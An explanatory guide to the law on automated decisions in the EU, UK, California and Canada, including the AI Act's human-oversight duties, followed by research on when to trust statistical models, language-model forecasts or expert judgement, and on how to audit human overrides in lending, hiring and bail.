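The EU generally prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means, while the UK now generally allows them. In the EU, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

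The invented lender would probably rely on the contract exception. But loan officers used to decide every application, so the lender would find it hard to argue that automation is necessary rather than just cheaper and faster.

The European Commission tried to make that argument easier in a package of changes to EU digital law, proposed on 19 November 2025 and tracked in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states' governments then negotiated over the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

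A Council draft is only a negotiating position, so anyone who plans to rely on Article 22 should look up the outcome under file number 2025/0360 (COD). The article applies as described here until a final act amends it. This proposal is separate from the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a law the EU adopted in July 2026, which amended the AI Act but not the GDPR.

The UK used to have the same Article 22. It replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, turn a general ban with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles don't apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026. A UK lender may now let its model refuse applicants with nobody involved, provided that it:

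- gives applicants information about the decision
- lets them make representations about it
- lets them obtain human intervention
- lets them contest it.

Two restrictions remain. An organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest to base such a decision on sensitive data. It also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance as being in the public interest.

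The UK lender can therefore either have properly equipped reviewers check all 10,000 applications, or let the model decide and have people review the cases of applicants who ask. If 100 ask, the second option needs far fewer staff, but the other refused applicants get no review.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* gives police forces their own version of these rules, limited to decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

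### How do California and Canada compare?

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, adopted in 2025, use a similar test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business generally has to give notice beforehand and let people opt out, though it can sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

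Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private lenders. Departments rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The European rules, by contrast, only distinguish significant decisions from others, so a refused overdraft and a refused mortgage may have to be treated the same way.

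### What does the AI Act add?

Whether the AI Act classes a system as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI systems that serve as their safety components. *Employment Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't change a system's class. It matters only as evidence that the system does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or merely improves work that a person has already completed.

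Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that will use it, or both.

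Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table's right-hand column suggests what each ability might require at the invented lender.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this might require at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Reviewers know that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and they can follow refusal rates over time |
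| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes real cases in which officers accepted a wrong score |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Reviewers know what chance of default a given score stands for |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The software lets a reviewer approve an application below the cut-off |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system, or stop it safely | Someone can halt automatic refusals and send waiting applications to officers |

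The clause on automation bias is the weakest of these. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, and a reviewer who is aware of it can still accept a wrong score. The power to override is more concrete, but a reviewer may never use it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The requirement is therefore open to Green's objection that policies give people oversight functions they can't reliably perform.

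Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has an additional rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" presumably means that the second person shouldn't just countersign the first person's answer. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though these are the areas where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

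The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time for each file and a manager who backs justified overrides.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. In most cases, they must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, a decision about them. Banks and other regulated financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by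 following the governance rules in financial services law.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I products the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also softened the general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers be competent.

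If a system is already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private lender that started using its model in November 2027 and didn't change the design could avoid Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. If it retrained the model, it would have to work out whether that was a significant change. Data protection law applies to existing systems without this delay.

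### A recruiter who sees only the top candidates

An employer receives 400 applications for one job. A model scores them all, and the recruiter's screen shows the 20 with the highest scores. The recruiter reads those 20 carefully and invites five people to interview. The 380 applicants outside the top 20 receive a rejection email.

The rejections of the 380 candidates who did not appear on the recruiter's screen were solely automated. The model evaluated these candidates, and nobody considered their applications before they were rejected. The rejections also had a significant effect, because the candidates lost the chance of a job. The employer might say that the recruiter makes the decisions and the model only helps, but this is true only for the 20 candidates on the screen.

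The ICO reached the same view of similar practices in its recruitment report, which includes *Meaningful human involvement*. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO drew on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated. It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and responses, can also consult CVs, and then decides, which it counts as meaningful involvement. A "show all candidates" button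 would therefore not be enough for the invented employer, because the recruiter would have to use it and consider the people it revealed.

A model that picks the top 20 candidates does much more than apply a simple rule, because each candidate's place depends on how the model evaluates that candidate and everyone else. This weakens another argument the employer could make, that a person set the rule "take the top 20", just as a shop decides which cards to accept. The ICO does acknowledge that employers may filter applications by specific criteria fixed in advance, but a plausible example would be "must hold a nursing licence", which doesn't depend on a model's evaluation of the candidates.

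In the UK, the employer can have the recruiter consider all 400 applications, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. It could shorten the list first by applying a genuine requirement, such as the licence. Or it can let the model reject people and provide the four safeguards, so that a rejected candidate can find out what happened and ask for a person to review the decision.

An employer in the EU would need one of the three exceptions. It would be hard to show that automated rejection is necessary for entering into a contract if one recruiter could read every application in a week. Explicit consent is doubtful because a candidate who expects to lose their chance at the job by refusing isn't choosing freely. If an outside company supplies the ranking, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that this company may itself be taking the decision, since the recruiter draws strongly on its scores.

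The AI Act will apply however the employer arranges the review. *Employment*, a European Commission page of worked examples, includes a tool that gives recruiters rankings such as "top 5 candidates", which they can override. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

A recruiter who sees only 20 names can't notice that the model has wrongly ranked somebody 300th. To oversee the model, someone needs to read at least some of the low-ranked applications. A random sample of the 380 rejected applications might show that the model marks people down for time spent caring for a child. Under data protection law, the unsampled rejections would still be solely automated, so the employer would also need to provide the safeguards for candidates.

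## Decide when to trust data and when to trust intuition

The law may lead an employer to have a recruiter consider all 400 applications, but it doesn't settle whether to follow the recruiter or the model when they disagree. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about a century. Their findings favour formulas more often than most professionals expect, but also show where experienced people deserve trust.

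### Experts against formulas

The earliest comparison of formal and informal prediction known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, he simply counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and earlier offences, were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

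In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether we make more accurate predictions about a person by weighing the facts in our heads or by putting them into a formula. His question was about how to combine facts of any kind, so even an interviewer's rating of an applicant's manner can go into the formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. One study had appeared to be an exception until a critic corrected it.

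*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better than the experts in 63 of them, about equal in 65, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap roughly like that between being right 60% and 50% of the time. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, even though in most studies the experts saw everything the formula used and more. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies where they did better had nothing obvious in common.

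These studies mostly come from psychology and medicine, so they are weaker evidence about sales forecasts than about judgements of people. When a formula and human judgement do equally well, the formula still has an advantage because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

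The formula can be simple. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a study in which 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each, including test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes and a colleague put the ten facts on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, which gave a correlation of 0.60. They also tried 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against the student, and these still averaged 0.51.

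Another of Dawes's examples is closer to the lender's work. Forty-three loan officers saw five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers beat it. (Dawes seems to have picked out this ratio after the fact, which probably flatters it.)

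Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each, and then judged how severe each case was overall. The overall judgements didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own ratings of the separate features did.

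### Why consistency helps so much

Experts lose to such crude rules largely because experts' judgements are inconsistent. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes this scatter in judgements, called noise, from bias, the error that a group of judges share.

Suppose a company's analysts forecast next year's sales growth. Their forecasts are on average 3 percentage points too high, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each analyst's error is the bias *b* plus that analyst's own deviation *e*, and its square is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over all the analysts. That leaves:

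mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For these analysts it is 3² + 4² = 25. Removing the bias would leave 16, while removing the noise would leave 9. The company would therefore gain more by getting its analysts to agree, even on a figure 3 points too high, than by correcting their optimism.

It could also average the forecasts of four analysts who work independently. The bias stays the same, but noise² falls from 16 to 4, so the mean squared error is 13. If the analysts talk first and their deviations become correlated at 0.5, noise² falls only to 10 and the mean squared error is 19. This is a good reason to collect the forecasts before the analysts confer.

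A formula that always gives the same answer for the same inputs has no noise in this sense. It would be more accurate than a typical analyst here if its forecast were off by less than 5 points, and more accurate than the four-analyst average if it were off by less than about 3.6. But it can still be badly biased, and everyone who uses it will share the bias.

A study by Goldberg shows how badly noise can affect expert judgement. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists diagnosed 861 patients from their scores on a personality test. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's own answers. Although the formulas only imitated the psychologists, 26 of the 29 formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they were based on. Unlike the psychologists, the formulas weighted the scores the same way every time.

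The equation needs a true answer to measure errors against, so it can't settle a choice about values, such as which of the two families should get the housing office's flat.

### When intuition is real skill

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, while Daniel Kahneman studied intuition that fails for much of his. They set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed.

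Klein and colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list and compare their options. The researchers expected the commanders to weigh two options, but the commanders usually thought of just one. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, which suggested a course of action, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or moved on to the next most plausible one. They could do this because they had seen many fires and learned the signs that a floor or a house was about to collapse.

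Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could similarly tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. The researchers later turned the cues into a course for new nurses. An organisation can sometimes do the same with its best people, which gives it explicit cues that it can test and perhaps put into a formula.

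Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for this kind of skill:

- **A regular environment.** The situation must offer cues that reliably go with what happens next.
- **Enough practice with good feedback.** The person must have had prolonged practice, and must have found out quickly and clearly whether each judgement was right.

Poker meets the first condition even though good players often lose hands, because good bets make money over time. Share prices don't meet it, because any public information that predicted a share's value would already be in its price.

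Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Less harmfully, a recruiter who gives promising recruits the best training may credit their later success to having picked well.

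Feeling confident in an intuition doesn't show that it is based on skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, yet he still felt certain. Skill also tends to be narrow. An auditor who is excellent at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting fraud, and is unlikely to notice where their skill ends.

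These conditions explain much of the formulas' success. When the cues are weak, people struggle to learn them and use them inconsistently, while a formula uses them consistently and gains a small advantage each time. Formulas also do better when the outcome is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses. Experts have the best chance between these extremes, when the cues are strong but the organisation has too few recorded cases, or too little time, to build and use a formula.

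### The broken leg

Even a good formula can miss a decisive fact. Meehl imagined one that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If we then learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, we would no longer trust the 84%. Broken legs are too rare for the researcher to have included them in the formula, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect a fair number of cases.

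Professionals often justify overriding a formula in this way. Grove and Meehl reply that when an expert and a formula disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. If experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They usually aren't, so they must be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree with it.

Even so, experts may be right about some broken legs. Grove and Meehl point out that many disagreements arise because the expert weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently, and these errors could hide a smaller number of good exceptions. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two, although companies that record the reason for each override can now do so. In the meantime, Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding.

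The cinema example suggests that the threshold should be a fact that others can verify and whose effect on the outcome is well understood. Anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. News that a loan applicant's employer closed this morning is similar, because a phone call can confirm it and losing a salary makes repayment much less likely. A loan officer's impression that an applicant is evasive doesn't meet the threshold, because a colleague can't verify it and the officer has no good evidence that evasive people are more likely to default.

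### What changes when models read free text

Someone used to have to turn an interview or a letter into numbers before a formula could use it. Grove and Meehl noted in 1996 that this was possible for anything one could write down, but laborious. Language models can now read the text directly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents an AI system for judgemental forecasting, which draws on unstructured information, experience and reasoning as well as the tables of data and simulations used in statistical forecasting. In a modest sample of questions, the system was highly competitive with the consensus of busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

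AI models have also beaten managers at a business forecast. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs predicted which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. The people's rankings correlated with the final result at between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

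Nobody could have looked up the answers, because the projects were still open and had started after the models' training data ended. But 30 projects on one site is a small sample, and most of the managers were not crowdfunding specialists. Combining people with AI didn't beat the best model alone, which fits the average result in a wider meta-analysis of human–AI combinations.

An experiment in forecasting share prices seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked to colleagues in small groups, and everyone forecast again. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts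 by about $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

The finding about accuracy is weak evidence against AI advice. Everyone forecast the price of the same share, so whichever group was more cautious would look more skilled if the price fell short of expectations. ChatGPT also had no live market data. The shift in optimism is more informative, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and the shift doesn't depend on what the price did later.

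In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause. Individual shares that have done well tend to fall back, but language models project the recent trend forward. The models also give forecast ranges that are too narrow. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that better prompts reduce the tendency only modestly. If four analysts consult the same model, averaging their forecasts will not remove an error they all got from it.

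Models that read text also leave people with less private information. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a language model to predict how optimistic individual chief financial officers would be in a survey. The predictions explained about 21% of the variation in the answers when the model had the least information about an officer and their firm, and 32% when it had ten to twelve characteristics. Some of the remaining 68% may be noise rather than inside knowledge. Predicting an officer's answer is also different from predicting whether that answer will prove right.

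A model can miss a fact even when it has the text. Harvard Business School describes an early experiment in which consultants worked on a brand strategy case, some with GPT-4 and some without. The decisive point was in the interview notes, and GPT-4 missed it. Consultants without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had guidance on writing prompts. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones would probably miss less, but an organisation that relies on a model's reading should still check a sample against the original documents.

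The lender's officers will still have some information that the model lacks. If the lender transcribes its calls, the model can use an applicant's statement that they start a new job on the first of the month. It can't use what the applicant said at the branch counter, or this morning's news if its data stops at yesterday. An officer can also ask the new employer to confirm the job, whereas a model that only reads the application can't check the claim.

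A simple test is for the officer to add the extra fact to the file and run the model again. If the recommendation changes, the officer has contributed private information without having to weigh it alone. If it doesn't, the officer should be able to explain why the model gives the fact too little weight.

### Credit, hiring, a new price and a merger

**Credit.** Kahneman and Klein use personal loans as an example of a decision that formulas should take over from people. Few borrowers default, and the signs that someone will are weak. The lender has thousands of similar cases to learn from, while an officer learns that a loan went bad only months later. Neither the officer's experience nor the model's records show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Officers should concentrate on getting the facts right and spotting "broken legs" (rare facts that the model leaves out and that justify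 overriding it). A large loan to an unusual business is different, because the lender may have no comparable cases. Even so, it should calculate a few simple ratios before anyone gives an opinion.

**Hiring.** Recruiters have plenty of practice but poor feedback, since they never see how the people they rejected would have done. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau that lists personnel selectors, stockbrokers and court judges among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly, and livestock judges and test pilots among those in which they perform well.

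Interviews may improve predictions less than they seem to. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, counsellors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading a long personal file. A formula using only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

An employer that hires ten people a year can't fit a statistical model, but it can still use Dawes's method. It chooses five or six qualities that matter for the job and has interviewers score each one separately before they talk. It then adds up the scores with equal weights. It should pass over the top candidate only for a reason as decisive as a broken leg. The process is still unfair if the chosen qualities disadvantage some groups for no good reason.

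**Pricing a new product.** Nobody has sold this product before. A sales director with long experience of similar products may have learned some real patterns, but can't know which of them apply here. Given the Kickstarter results, it may also be worth asking an AI model for a forecast, although raising money from enthusiasts isn't the same as selling at a given price.

Feedback comes quickly once the product is on sale. Suppose it costs £10 to make and sells 1,000 units a week at £20, for a profit of £10,000. At £25 the profit on each unit is £15, so the higher price is more profitable if the company still sells at least 667 units a week. It can try both prices in comparable shops and find out within weeks. The company can use intuition to decide which prices to try, but should use the test results to choose between them.

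A chief executive may do a handful of mergers in a career. Each takes years to play out, and by then its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened. Mergers therefore meet neither condition for skilled intuition, and there are too few similar cases for a reliable formula. People have to decide because nothing better is available, but the executives' confidence should carry little weight.

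The board can still break the decision into parts. Data may show how many customers the two firms share or how many left after earlier takeovers. For the rest, each director can write down an estimate before the group discusses them. Klein's "premortem" also helps once a group has begun to commit to a decision. The team imagines that the merger has gone ahead and been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. They then read out their reasons in turn. The leader goes first, which makes it easier for others to voice doubts.

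### Whether data pays, and why people resist it

Firms that rely on data seem to perform better. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim surveyed 179 large listed companies for *Strength in Numbers* (2011). Those that based more of their decisions on data had output and productivity 5–6% higher than their other investments and use of information technology would predict. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may be more likely both to use data and to do well. The researchers used statistical methods to address this, but only an experiment could rule it out. The result also averages over many kinds of decision, so it doesn't show that data would improve a firm's mergers as much as its stock control.

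People sometimes reject a formula even when it predicts better than human judgement. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had ever found a clinician who did better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

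Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals, however, discounted the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy suffered.

The two results are compatible, because people may start out trusting an algorithm and turn against it when they see it fail, while forgiving similar failures in themselves. Staff's feelings about a model are weak evidence of how good it is. The lender should show officers the model's errors alongside their own, on the same applications.

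Later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments can do only limited damage, so allowing them may be a low-risk way to get people to accept a sales forecast. This is less suitable for the lender, because an officer who can move a score by only a few points often can't change the outcome, and so lacks the authority that meaningful human involvement requires.

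### A procedure for sorting decisions

An organisation can sort its decisions with the following steps. It should treat each part of a large decision separately, because the parts may need different methods.

1. **Separate predictions from choices about values.** "Will this applicant repay?" is a prediction. "How many bad loans will we accept in order to help more people?" is for accountable people to decide.
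2. **Look for similar past cases with known outcomes.** If there are plenty, build a statistical model and compare it with the current method on cases that the builders didn't use. Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula. Use whichever method makes the less harmful errors, and keep checking it, because a change in the economy or the customers can make a formula obsolete.
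3. **If there are too few cases, try a simple score.** Ask experienced people which facts matter and in which direction, put the facts on a common scale and add them up with equal weights.
4. **If a score isn't practical, examine the expert's history.** Rely on intuition if the situation is regular and the person has had long practice at this particular task, with quick and clear feedback. Ask for a record of past judgements, including the wrong ones.
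5. **If the expert's history doesn't justify trust either, assume that every forecast is poor.** Average several independent estimates, hold a premortem, and look for a way to start small or keep the decision reversible.
6. **Agree beforehand what justifies an exception.** Require a fact that a colleague can verify and that has a strong, well-understood effect on the outcome. Record each exception and what happened afterwards. If the same fact keeps coming up, add it to the formula.

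## Check whether overrides improve on the model

An organisation that records each exception and its outcome can work out whether the exceptions were worth making, provided it makes a fair comparison. Suppose 5% of the loans that the lender's officers approved went bad, and the lender estimates that the rate would have been 6% with the model alone. The officers may have achieved the lower rate simply by refusing more applicants.

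### Compare people and the model at the same approval rate

The lender can remove this effect by moving the model's cut-off until the model would approve the same share of applicants as the officer. If the officer differs from the model only in being more cautious, both will then reject the same low-scoring applicants, and their bad-loan rates will match. Any remaining gap comes from disagreement about which applicants are risky, and the one with the lower rate is the better judge of that.

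The model's rate is hard to calculate because the officers refused some of the applicants it would have approved, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Leaving them out makes the model look better than it is if the officers refused them for good reasons. Assuming an outcome for them doesn't help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced the same problem with bail judges, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. They first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

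They solved the problem by using the way the court assigned its cases. About 60 judges worked rotating shifts, so the judge a defendant faced depended on when the defendant was arrested and not on anything about the defendant. Economists call this assignment quasi-random because its effect is much like drawing lots. The judges saw similar groups of defendants but released different shares of them. If a judge releases nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among those released is roughly the rate for the whole group. If no judge is that lenient, the researchers can plot the misconduct rate of the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, and extend the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the rate for the whole group.

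The lender could do the same if it handed out files at random. Suppose one officer approves 80% of all applicants, and 7% of those loans go bad. With its cut-off moved, the model would also approve 80%, or 8,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants. The lender now looks only at those 8,000:

- Officer A approves 80% of the ones on their desk, and 4% of the loans go bad.
- Officer B approves 90%, and 5% go bad.
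- Officer C approves 95%, and 5.5% go bad.

The bad-loan rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the approval rate, so it would reach 6%, which is the model's rate, if someone approved all 8,000. The officer with a 7% rate did worse than the model.

The estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond the most lenient officer, so it is most reliable when that officer approves nearly everyone in the group. It fails if the lender sends its hardest files to its most senior staff, because the officers then see different kinds of applicant.

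### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, they saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime before the case ended. Bail is a good test because the researchers could measure what the judges were supposed to achieve. The data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

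Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of about 15%, than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

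The judges may have cared about something else, such as preventing violence, so the researchers repeated the analysis for violent offences alone, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. They also looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at more and less serious charges. In each of these groups, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But the judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the result is weaker evidence about professionals who have time to investigate.

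The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. Years of experience didn't predict who would do well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

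The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. A manager who looked only at override rates could not have identified them. The two groups differed in how they used private information. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though these facts were weak predictors of risk. These judges also paid too little attention to warnings in the report that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim.

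The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they dealt with a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable change. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

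Whether someone overrides a model also depends on the consequences they might face. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm advised it. So a loan officer who never overrides the lender's model may agree with it, or may have good private information and be afraid to use it.

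### Test whether experts know something the model doesn't

Grove and Meehl pointed out that an expert who is less accurate than a model overall may still know something useful, because errors in judging the ordinary facts can hide the cases where the expert was right to make an exception.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such hidden knowledge. At the lender, it would work as follows:

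1. Officers write down a prediction, "will repay" or "won't repay", for every applicant. The lender uses only those who got a loan, so that it knows the outcomes.
2. It pairs up borrowers whose records are identical, or nearly so, in everything the model uses.
3. It counts the officers' wrong predictions.
4. For each pair, it tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, it swaps the two predictions, so that each borrower gets the one the officer made for the other. It then counts the errors again.
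5. It repeats step 4 a thousand times, starting from the original predictions each time.

If the officers know only what is in the record, they can't tell the two borrowers in a pair apart. Swapping the two predictions should then be as likely to remove errors as to add them, and the real error count should be typical of the shuffled counts. If the real count is lower than almost all of the shuffled ones, the officers must know something that isn't in the record.

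Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors decided whom to admit. A standard risk score adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital after an early discharge.

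| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Share of serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score, admitting anyone above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |

The score looks better overall, although it misses slightly more serious cases. But the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts behind the score. In 44 of these pairs, doctors had admitted only one patient, and only one turned out to be a serious case. They had admitted the serious case in 42 of those 44 pairs. If they had known only the nine facts, they would have got about 22 right by chance. They may, for example, have asked whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score.

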